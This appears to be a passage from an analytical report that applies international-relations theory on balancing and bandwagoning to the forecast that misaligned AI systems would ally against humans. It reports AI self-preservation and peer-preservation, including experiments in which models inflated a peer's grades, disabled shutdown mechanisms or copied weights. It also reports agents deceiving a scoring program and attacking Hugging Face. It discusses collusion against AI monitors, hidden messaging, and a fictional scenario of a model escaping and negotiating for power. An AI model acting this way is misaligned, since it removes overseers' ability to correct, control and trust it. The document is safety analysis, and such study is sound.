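Vasquez also thought Schweller's conditions failed to fit his own examples. Schweller expected bandwagoning mainly from dissatisfied states that faced no threat, but his examples included Prussia, Austria, Russia and Spain in the Napoleonic Wars, all of which France threatened.

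Vasquez also doubted Christensen and Snyder's argument that leaders in the 1930s passed the buck because they believed defence was stronger than attack. Beliefs about attack and defence varied by weapon. In 1938 General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, feared that Germany would destroy it within days, and British leaders feared a knockout blow from the air. Vasquez added that Britain took longer to decide to fight in 1914, when leaders supposedly favoured quick and total commitment, than it did in 1939. Christensen and Snyder answered that Britain was slower to send troops in 1939. Vasquez was measuring the decision to go to war, while Christensen and Snyder were measuring the sending of an army.

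Another of Vasquez's examples was a 1997 study by Michael Mastanduno of American policy after the Cold War. Mastanduno found that the United States and other major powers did not behave in security matters as balance-of-power theory predicts, and he acknowledged that this was a puzzle for the theory. He did find support for it in America's pursuit of economic advantage over its rivals. Vasquez replied that several other theories, including Marxist ones, predict the same thing. Vasquez's argument is stronger, because a government can seek good terms of trade without trying to restrain anyone.

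### What Waltz and Walt replied

Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, argued that Vasquez had misunderstood what a test is. Waltz held that a theory is meant mainly to explain and only secondarily to predict. He also held that facts cannot simply refute a theory, because scholars need some theory to decide what the facts are. They have to work back and forth between what a theory implies and an uncertain record. Waltz had long admired Lakatos for this reason. According to the website E-IR, he wrote that Lakatos "demolishes the notion that one can test theories by pitting them against facts".

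The disagreements about coding support Waltz on this point. A historian cannot simply look up whether Bavaria balanced in 1805, for example. But if states hid or bandwagoned under every reasonable coding rule, that would still count against a theory that says they tend to balance.

Waltz dismissed Schroeder's evidence, as Vasquez quotes him, as a "melange of irrelevant diplomatic lore". He cited instead how states reacted to a handful of rulers who sought dominance, from the Habsburg Charles V to Hitler. Vasquez thought this was too easy a test, because conquerors who keep attacking will end up at war with most of their neighbours whether or not anyone tries to balance. He gave much the same answer to Christensen and Snyder, who had asked how Germany could have lost the Second World War if nobody had balanced against it. He proposed counting a state as balancing only if it chose to check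 a dangerous power rather than take one of its other options. This is a fair minimum. By that standard, the Soviet Union and the United States did not balance against Germany simply by fighting back after 1941, though American aid to Britain before then would qualify.

Waltz also had a narrower defence, that he was explaining international outcomes and not what individual states do. John Mearsheimer, himself a realist, rejects this in *Reckless States and Realism*. He argues that great powers do much to shape outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict their behaviour is unlikely to predict outcomes reliably. In a system with only five or six great powers, one unexpected decision can change the outcome, whereas prices in a large market can sometimes be easier to predict than the decisions behind them.

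In *The Progressive Power of Realism*, Walt (1997) objected that most historians and philosophers of science had given up Lakatos's model, and that Vasquez had overlooked relevant research and mistaken disagreement among realists for decline. Walt saw realism as a family of theories that can contradict one another without any of them being empty. He also claimed that his own theory had revealed new facts, such as the failure of most states to balance against the United States during the Cold War. Vasquez answered that this was more of the evidence that had already contradicted Waltz.

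Walt is right that someone can refute his theory without refuting Schweller's. Evidence could contradict either theory, provided that researchers measure threats or ambitions independently of the alliances they want to explain. Vasquez is also right that realism as a whole gains no support from findings that fit one realist theory and contradict another. Scholars should therefore say which theory a count is meant to test and what result would be evidence against it.

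Levy and Thompson later came closer to what Vasquez had asked for by saying where balancing should occur and why, and then testing the claim. They already knew the broad outline of European history when they made the prediction, but their conditions were clear enough that the statistics could have contradicted it.

### Legro and Moravcsik's criticism

Legro and Moravcsik (1999) agreed with much of Vasquez's analysis but thought he had chosen the wrong test. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, they argued that balancing is weak evidence for realism because other theories predict it too. A government might oppose a neighbour because it fears the neighbour's army, because the two have hostile ideologies, or because a shared institution has convinced it that others will help. All three would appear in a dataset as balancing, so even an accurate count of how often states balance would not establish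 that the distribution of power was the reason.

They also objected to what they called minimal realism, which assumes little more than that no authority stands above states and that states act rationally. Almost every theory of international politics makes both assumptions. In their view, recent realists had explained awkward cases by borrowing from rival theories, which give more weight to what societies want, what leaders believe, or what institutions do. This is partly a dispute about labels, although they denied it. But it also matters in practice, because they found that realists usually tested their explanations only against other kinds of realism. A study that compares balancing against power with balancing against threats can't show whether domestic politics would have explained the same alliances better.

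Legro and Moravcsik wanted to keep realism but proposed restricting the name to theories about conflict and material power. Some realists replied that this would exclude Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, who thought public opinion shaped American policy. Walt's theory might not qualify either, because it gives weight to what governments believe about one another's intentions. His survey of Middle Eastern alliances is equally informative whether or not he counts as a realist.

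### The main studies compared

The table shows what each of the main studies examined, what it treated as balancing, and what it found. The newest dataset, which the Lee Kuan Yew School published in 2025, scores countries rather than counting decisions.

| Study | Sample | What it treats as balancing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walt | Middle Eastern alliances, 1955–79 | Allying against the most threatening state | Far more common than bandwagoning |
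| Labs | A few small states under threat | Opposing the threatening power, even if others do most of the fighting | Small states mostly did not join the power that threatened them |
| Schroeder | European diplomacy over about 300 years, case by case | Using power, alone or with others, to control an opponent | Less common than hiding, transcending and bandwagoning |
| Schweller | Selected cases from five centuries | Opposing the stronger side, usually to keep what one has | Bandwagoning common, often for gain |
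| Whiteneck | Seven states facing France after 1792 | Fighting France before coming to terms with it | Five of the seven fought first |
| Savic and Shirkey | 87 voluntary entries into wars since 1816 | Entering a war to oppose a threat | 36 balanced and 51 bandwagoned |
| Reiter | Small powers after each world war | No separate category; alliance with a great power or neutrality | Past experience mattered much more than threat |
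| Levy and Thompson, on land | European great powers, 1495–1999 | Forming a coalition against the leading land power | Systematic when that power approached hegemony |
| Levy and Thompson, at sea | Great powers over five centuries | Forming a coalition against the leading sea power | Less common than alliances with that power |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Eight case studies and a count of more than forty state systems | Acting to check a state that could dominate the system | Balanced and dominated outcomes about equally common |
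| Lee Kuan Yew School | Ten south-east Asian countries, 1995–2024 | No count; an average score between China and the United States | Only the Philippines clearly on the American side in 2019–24 |

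## The prediction that AI systems would ally against humans

The prediction applies when several AI systems have goals that differ from each other's and from those of humans, and humans can shut down or retrain any of them. A shutdown would stop a system from pursuing its goal, and retraining could give it a different one. Systems that would otherwise be rivals therefore face the same threat, and the prediction is that they would cooperate to remove it.

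An alliance of AI systems against humans would be external balancing, in the terms used for states, with humans as the dominant power. An event counts as an example only if AI systems with different goals act together because of the power humans hold over them. Copies of one model that cooperate on a shared task don't qualify, and neither do rival systems that cooperate only to win a game.

### Playing AI systems off against each other

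Much of the argument for this prediction responds to a proposal for controlling misaligned AI systems, meaning those whose goals conflict with the goals of the people they are supposed to serve. Under the proposal, humans would have one system supervise another and reward it for reporting misconduct. Two systems that are misaligned with humans in different ways are probably also misaligned with each other, so the supervisor would have no obvious reason to protect the other system.

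Some proponents of the forecast reply that very good reasoners facing the same problem tend to reach the same conclusion, so each system could predict what the others would do and coordinate with them without communicating. Others suggest that AI systems could inspect one another's code and jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. Humans could not join such an agreement, because they would not know how to specify their goals precisely or check that the successor had them.

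Both replies assume a great deal. A system can rely on an unspoken agreement only if it is confident that the others reason as it does, and it could be shut down if it is wrong. To build a trustworthy successor, the systems would have to solve a problem that human researchers have not solved, and do so under human supervision.

A simpler argument assumes only that AI systems would communicate with one another better than humans can. Oligarchs who fear and hate one another can still exploit the rest of a country together. On this account, they can do so because they talk often and understand one another quickly, while the people they exploit rarely get to negotiate. Each exchange gives those taking part another chance to improve their terms. AI systems might likewise exchange thousands of messages in the time a human takes to read one, and might hide some of them in ordinary text.

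### The colonial analogy

Proponents illustrate the point with a story about a pre-industrial people whose land two rival industrial nations want. Its leader offers to guide one nation to valuable resources and lure the other into a trap, in return for protection. But the two nations meet each other far more often than they meet the leader. One of them hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another quarrel. The other works out the plan and makes a better offer, and the two nations divide the land between them.

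Critics answer that colonisers mostly fought each other, while local peoples took sides. Many historical cases support this. Tlaxcala joined Spain against the Aztecs in 1519, and native peoples fought on both sides of the wars between Britain and France in North America. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, made peace with both the French and the English in 1701 and profited from their rivalry for about half a century.

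But colonisers sometimes did cooperate as the story describes. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African government took part. Proponents also question how often colonised peoples benefited from playing one side against the other. The Haudenosaunee lost most of their leverage in 1763, when France gave up its mainland North American territory. As one critic points out, the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, whom English colonists and their native allies nearly destroyed in 1637. But the United States still forced most of the Cherokee off their land in the 1830s.

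The critics are therefore right that strong rivals often fail to ally, but this is not very reassuring, because humans could lose control even to AI systems that were fighting one another.

The analogy also casts AI systems as the colonisers, and so as the strong party, whereas a balancing argument requires them to be the weak one. One aim of the powers that met in Berlin was to avoid conflict with each other, and they were not combining out of fear of African states. AI systems might balance against humans while humans can still shut all of them down, and might collude as the colonisers did after humans lose that ability. Evidence that strong powers collude therefore does little to support the prediction that AI systems would balance, particularly because humans who can shut them down may also be able to cut off their communication.

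Other critics question the assumption that every system would be misaligned. If some had aims closer to those of humans, they might side with humans, and the rest might then ally against both. Others suggest running AI systems as services that complete one short task and keep no memory of it, which would leave them little opportunity to conspire. This might work for some uses, but companies now also run agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves for days at a time.

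### A scenario with two misaligned systems

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes in detail how an alliance might form. In this fictional scenario, Agent-4, the best model of a leading American company, has long-term goals that conflict with its developers' and expects them to find out. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The copy contacts Deep-1, China's leading model, which is also misaligned. Each would probably end up powerless against the United States on its own, so they merge their operations.

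Each of the two AI systems would do best to cooperate while it was useful and then betray the other. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that they depend on each other, so neither can ever seize power alone. States have rarely had such a guarantee. The pact between Stalin and Hitler, for example, lasted less than two years.

The alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-1 is balancing in the full sense, but the wider conflict is not between AI systems and humans, because a third model, Elara-3, is aligned and works for the United States. After the American government shuts Agent-4 down, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself online and persuades more than a dozen governments to use it, partly by warning them about American dominance. Agent-4 and Deep-2, an improved Deep-1, estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, so they negotiate with Elara-3. Deep-2 gets half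 of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three systems then design a new AI to enforce the agreement, and they hide most of the agreement from other governments.

A scenario can show that a chain of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped choose the scenario's events, found the upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in the project's tabletop exercises. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post objected that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove to Elara-3 that they had dangerous weapons, even though they needed to conceal them. Another expected an AI to team up with some humans rather than take on all of them at once. This seems right for any system that still depends on human governments for computers and electricity,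 and it makes a coalition of AI systems alone less likely.

### Bargaining and war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks why AI systems and humans with conflicting goals would fight when they could make a deal. He uses a standard model in which two sides compete for a stock of resources and war destroys part of it. If the AI side has a 30 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, fighting gives the AI side an expected 24 per cent of the original stock (0.3 × 0.8) and humans 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8). Any agreement that gives the AI side between 24 and 44 per cent is therefore better for both sides than war.

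War can still occur if the two sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually severe. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and neither side has an earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Agreements would be hard to trust because AI systems keep improving. If the AI side's chance of winning rose from 30 to 70 per cent, it could then expect 56 per cent from fighting and would demand at least that much. Humans who foresaw this might prefer to fight early, and AI systems that expected an early attack might strike first.

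An off-switch is especially hard to bargain over because whichever side concedes, AI systems by accepting one or humans by giving it up, weakens its own position in every later negotiation. Savic and Shirkey regard this kind of commitment problem as the cause of all balancing between states.

Goldstein's model explains why two sides might fight, but it assumes that the AI systems are on one side. He describes how they might unite. They could start by going on strike against companies that employ them, then pool money for research, and later form police forces to protect one another. They could also use cyberattacks to punish systems that refused to contribute. Punishment would help prevent free-riding, but the first systems to resist would have to take the risk before anyone could enforce cooperation.

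Goldstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a mob of twenty facing one man with six bullets. The mob could easily overpower him, but only if its members coordinate. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems with varied designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to act together. He also suggests giving them some rights within existing states, so that they identify with those states instead of with one another. If he is right about variety, the conditions for balancing partly conflict, since systems with different goals may also reason differently.

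### AI systems in strategy games

Chupilkin (2026) tested parts of these arguments in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* by having four current language models play 320 short games. In each round, every player either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best if it attacked while the others did nothing, and worst if it did nothing while another attacked.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
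|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Two players who could send messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew the game had ten rounds | 100% |

Messages reduced conflict even though the players could break their promises, which gives some support to the argument that communication helps AI systems cooperate. But the players had no way to form an alliance, and none was stronger than the rest, so balancing was impossible. The frequent attacks in the three-player version also suggest that AI systems under threat may attack one another.

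*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game, based on the board game Risk, in which players could form alliances. Four players competed for territory and could negotiate in private, but nothing forced them to keep their agreements. In 82 of the games, one human played against three AI agents. The table compares the human players with AI agents that started from the same positions in games without humans.

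| | Humans | Average of several AI models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counter-offer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of military support per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

Humans won 34 of the 82 games, but would probably have won less than a quarter if the three AI agents had regularly allied against them. The agents agreed to deals readily but broke about three in ten, and their private reasoning showed deception in about a fifth of negotiations. Agents that O'Neill and colleagues instructed to deceive when necessary won 32.7 per cent of their games, up from 22.2 per cent.

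This is weak evidence against the forecast. The sample instructions identify players only by colour, so the agents probably did not know which opponent was human. The human also could not shut down or retrain them. And because only one player could win, every alliance had to end in betrayal, whereas AI systems that escaped human control might be able to share the gains.

A better test would give the systems different goals, let them communicate, and vary whether a human player could shut them down. If they cooperated more when the human had that power, this would be evidence of balancing. Research on groups of more than two has barely begun. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) says that analysis of how language models form coalitions is "conspicuously absent from the literature", which mostly covers two-player games.

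### Models that protect other models from shutdown

Some experiments do involve the threat of shutdown. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers gave eight leading models tasks that, if done honestly, would get another model shut down. A model might have to grade the other's poor work or clear a server that held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All eight sometimes protected the other model by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. The researchers had not asked them to protect it, and had told them nothing about it except how it had dealt with them in the past.

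The rate of such behaviour reached 99 per cent in the most extreme case. Models behaved this way more often when the other model had been cooperative, but still did so when it had been uncooperative. They also tried harder to preserve themselves when another model was present.

This comes closer to the forecast than the strategy games do, because the models interfered with human control over an AI system. But the protected model did nothing in return, and the two made no plan together. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity". A later replication helps separate these explanations. It replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models it tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

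A general aversion to harm therefore seems the better explanation, at least for those models. A system that protects both people and AI systems is not siding with AI systems against humans. It could still make balancing easier, because it may refuse when humans rely on it to supervise or shut down another AI system.

### The Hugging Face attack

The largest known case of unsanctioned cooperation between AI agents happened in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

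The agents were trying to pass the test. Flaws in it gave many of them tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they looked for ways to deceive the automated scoring program. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked, and found little sign that the agents wished to escape human control. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. He also reports that one internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity and a second for roughly 5 per cent.

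The attack was therefore not balancing. Most of the agents were copies of one model with much the same aim, so they were more like soldiers in one army than allied states. They were responding to the threat of a failing score.

The incident does weaken one reason for doubting the forecast, that isolated AI systems would be unable to organise. More than fifty agents joined the discussion within a few hours of the first message. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the hierarchy they developed, in which one agent assigned work to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, which a purely self-interested agent would have left to somebody else. This willingness may not carry over to rival AI systems, because agents with an impossible task had little to lose and a common solution would have helped all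 of them.

How common the cooperation was depends on what one counts, as it does with states. The 700 attackers were less than 4 per cent of all the agents OpenAI started, but they were the great majority of those using the message board at the height of the attack. The lower figure is a poor measure of willingness, because most agents never found the board. At least one agent that learned of the attack judged it malicious and did not join.

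The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had AI systems do much of the reading. One of these systems had itself carried out about 5 per cent of the activity, and the investigators found that AI analysts sometimes described the agents' behaviour too favourably.

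## What the record of states implies for AI systems

The strategy games and the Hugging Face attack did not test whether AI systems with different goals would unite against humans, so the forecast still depends largely on the analogy with states. Walt, Schroeder, and Levy and Thompson were writing only about states, so applying their findings to AI systems is this report's inference, except where it cites an author who has written about AI.

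### Which states AI systems resemble

The forecast for AI systems depends on which states we compare them to. Levy and Thompson found that European great powers systematically formed coalitions against a land power that came close to hegemony. Weaker states more often stayed neutral, looked for a protector or gave way.

AI systems under human control look more like the weaker states. People own the computers these systems run on, and under current law a company may delete or alter its own models as it likes. People also design the systems, whereas even Luxembourg had a government that Germany had not designed.

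*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) sorts AI systems by power, which helps show when each comparison applies. Humans can reliably control low-power systems. Moderate-power systems could win or lose a conflict with humans, and high-power systems could overpower humanity whenever they chose. The record of weaker states seems to fit low-power systems, and the record of great powers seems to fit moderate-power ones. Neither fits high-power systems, which would be in the conqueror's position. Salib and Goldstein put current systems in the low-power group, though the Hugging Face attack a month later suggests that human control was already not fully reliable.

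Even the great-power comparison is imperfect, because great powers usually combined against a state that was approaching dominance, whereas humans already dominate AI systems. Peoples living under an empire may be a closer match. Babylonia, for example, helped to overthrow Assyria only after Assyria had weakened. Goldstein suggests a similar comparison with civil war, likening AI systems and humans to two ethnic groups in one country. He cites research showing that states with weak political institutions are especially prone to civil war. If this carries over, a revolt by AI systems would depend at least as much on weaknesses in human control as on what the systems had to gain.

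Levy and Thompson's explanation, that great powers most fear threats to their territory and political systems, gives more support to the forecast. Retraining can change an AI system's goals, which is more intrusive than anything Louis XIV did to his neighbours. Systems able to resist might therefore have a strong motive to do so.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) applies the history of alliances in the opposite direction, with humans as the balancers and AI as the would-be hegemon. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, argues that rival states should unite against that threat, as earlier rivals united against Persia and Nazi Germany. It lists seven coalitions and no cases in which threatened states failed to combine, so the list shows that enemies can cooperate but not how often they do. Most Greek cities stayed out of the alliance against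 Persia, and the Soviet Union had a pact with Hitler until he invaded it.

### The conditions that favoured balancing

States were more likely to balance when they shared a severe threat. Shutdown or retraining would be a severe threat to a system with long-term goals, but much less of one to a system whose only goal is to finish its current task. The threat would also rarely fall on every system at once, just as Qin's rivals were rarely all under attack at once. Salib and Goldstein point out that a model whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an 80 per cent overlap. When the owner makes the switch, the replacement gets the old model's computers.

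Balancing also requires allies that can communicate and have something to contribute. Wijk and colleagues found that isolation does not reliably prevent communication. It is less clear what AI systems could contribute while humans own the computers and power stations. Balancing states often relied on a rich outsider, and for AI systems the only comparable outsiders are human governments and companies. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a misaligned system might try to move to its owner's competitor in exchange for resources or some freedom. If AI systems follow the historical pattern, their first coalitions will probably include humans and oppose other humans.

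A system would also have to be confident that others would join. In the coalition model, a state that joins a failed coalition suffers a penalty, and for an AI system the penalty could be deletion. Humans can easily undermine that confidence by rewarding any system that reports a plot, provided the systems believe they would get the reward. Humans can also stage false invitations to rebel, and so test loyalty more easily than any conqueror could test its neighbours'. A system that can't tell a test from a real invitation has another reason to decline.

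The last condition is that staying out is not safe, and AI systems are worse off in this respect than many neutral states were. Some neutrals survived both world wars by staying out, but a model that quietly obeys will still be replaced when its company builds a better one. AI systems in general are becoming more powerful, which would normally be a reason to wait, but any one model soon becomes weaker than its successors, which may not share its goals. A misaligned model with long-term goals therefore has a reason to act early, even if its chances are poor. This makes resistance more likely than it was for small states, though a model with little time might try to escape or influence its successor's training without looking for allies.

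### Staying out or siding with humans

An AI system that hid, in Schroeder's sense, would neither resist human control nor help to enforce it. It might do its ordinary work but refuse to monitor, retrain or shut down other systems. A system that feigned obedience until it was strong enough to resist would instead be delaying, which is what Savic and Shirkey think Britain and France did in the 1930s.

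If an AI system openly refused a job, humans could fairly easily give it to another system. Quiet neutrality would be more dangerous. If humans rely on one system to report another's misconduct and it reports nothing, it helps the other system, much as Sweden helped Germany by letting German soldiers cross its territory.

A system that sided with humans might report plots or search for escaped copies of other models. This would be bandwagoning only if its goals conflicted with human ones, since a system that shared human goals would already be on their side. Its motive might be gain, such as more computing power, or fear of being on the losing side. If it feared other AI systems more than humans, Walt would call its choice balancing. That fear would be reasonable, because a system that helped to overthrow humans might then face a stronger AI that nobody could restrain.

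Help won with rewards may not last, as Louis XIV found with England. An AI system might also hedge by serving its owner while keeping the option of moving to a competitor.

### Legal rights as an offer of shelter

Salib and Goldstein's proposal can be seen as an offer of shelter, although they do not call it that. They would give capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. At present AI systems are property, so they cannot keep what they earn, and no court would enforce a promise made to one.

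The argument starts from a game in which AI systems and humans each either attack the other side or leave it alone. Humans can attack by shutting the systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. In each pair of payoffs, the first number is the AI side's and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

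Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1000, although peace would have given each 3000.

A right not to be deleted may not be enough to prevent this, because humans could still make the systems work constantly for human ends. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an obedient AI side then gets 1500 and humans get 3500. Both sides prefer this outcome, since the AI side would get 1000 by revolting and humans would get 3000 by leaving AI alone. The AI side's position is then much like that of a client state that survives but has little freedom.

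Salib and Goldstein think this arrangement is too fragile. If attacking a side that doesn't fight back were worth 3999 instead of 5000, humans would still have to give up at least 1000 of it to make obedience as good as revolt for the AI side. They would keep at most 2999 and would do better to leave AI alone, so the arrangement would collapse. The promise is also hard to believe, because humans lose something whenever they keep it.

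Trade is different because both sides gain by continuing it. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack will prefer to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AI systems rights early, while humans could still dominate them, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

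The calculation ignores discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed, but this holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3000, however long trade continues, and attacking is the better choice. A 0.1 per cent chance before each exchange that humans will revoke the rights has the same effect. The numbers are only illustrative, and larger gains from trade would make attacking less attractive, but the promise to uphold the rights would have to be very reliable.

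Salib and Goldstein accept that their arrangement, like American protection of Iceland, would last only while each side had something the other wanted. They argue that this could continue even after AI systems surpass humans at every task. A system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work, since people can live without advanced chips. But a system short of energy would compete with humans for something they need. Once AI systems had surpassed humans, the arrangement would depend on whether they still found humans useful.

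As in other cases of shelter, the weaker side would give up some freedom in return for protection. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves freely, and suggest that the law might make them record how they use computing power.

Legal rights might also let AI systems gather resources for a later attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful system without rights would try to disempower humans anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. They concede that the delay could make the conflict much more destructive. Their reply also depends on such systems attacking by default. Most weaker states without a protector did not attack the dominant power, so the danger of strengthening an AI system in a similar position deserves more weight.

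The model has only one AI player, so it can't show whether rights would divide a potential AI coalition. Rome's history suggests that they might. Rome survived its defeat at Cannae partly because many Italian communities had a stake in its success. But the same rights would let AI systems make contracts with one another and pool their money, which Goldstein describes as an early step towards collective action.

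### Why a low frequency is limited comfort

If AI systems behaved like weaker states, most of them would probably not join a coalition against humans. This would be only partly reassuring, because a few strong opponents can be enough to defeat a dominant power. Most small European states tried to stay out of the Second World War, and a handful of great powers defeated Germany anyway. Similarly, the choices of the few most capable AI systems, or of those that run power grids or write other systems' code, could matter more than the choices of thousands of others.

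AI systems that stayed out at first might also join the winning side later, as Fox found small states tended to do. An AI system's obedience while humans are firmly in control is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if that control began to fail. AI systems might react to news of a successful revolt within minutes, whereas Bavaria left Napoleon about nine months after the Prussian general Yorck's truce with Russia.

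Late switching can also help humans, because systems that were waiting have a reason to side with them if the first revolt clearly fails. How humans handle the first serious revolt may therefore matter more than how many systems wanted to join it.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Some differences between AI systems and states could make joint balancing more likely. Copies of one AI model may avoid the collective-action problem. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. In the coalition model, where three of five states must join, three copies that always make the same choice would not need to guess what the others will do. They could succeed by themselves, and each would gain 9.

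Besides the faster communication that proponents of the forecast expect, different AI models would have the advantage of a divided opponent. The models in Goldstein and in Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player, but companies and governments compete with one another. As Salib and Goldstein note, a company keeps the benefits of shutting down a misaligned model while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. The dominant side may also have a buck-passing problem of its own, with each company or government leaving the work of restraining AI to the others.

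The same differences could also prevent a coalition. Copies share weaknesses as well as goals, so a company that discovers a hidden aim in one can retrain or withdraw them all. Models with different goals would still have to trust each other. Sceptics doubt that one system could understand another's code well enough to rely on it, or be sure that the other had not hidden a backup copy to break the agreement later. Promises between models may also be short-lived, because companies often replace models and the replacements need not keep their predecessors' promises. Human rivalries could also divide AI systems, as the Cold War divided Middle Eastern states when competing states took opposing superpowers as patrons.

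The largest difference between states and AI systems is that humans train AI systems and can try to choose their goals. Napoleon could reward or threaten the ruler of Bavaria, but he could not change what the ruler wanted. Selection also differs: Waltz expected states that neglected their own survival to disappear, whereas companies tend to remove models that resist them. This should make resistance rarer, but companies can remove only the models whose resistance they detect, so some that conceal it well may remain.

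These differences seem to make cooperation easier among copies of one model but harder among models with different goals, which are the ones the forecast is about. The theory of balancing would be least useful if a single model did most of the world's work, because that model might be able to resist humans without allies.
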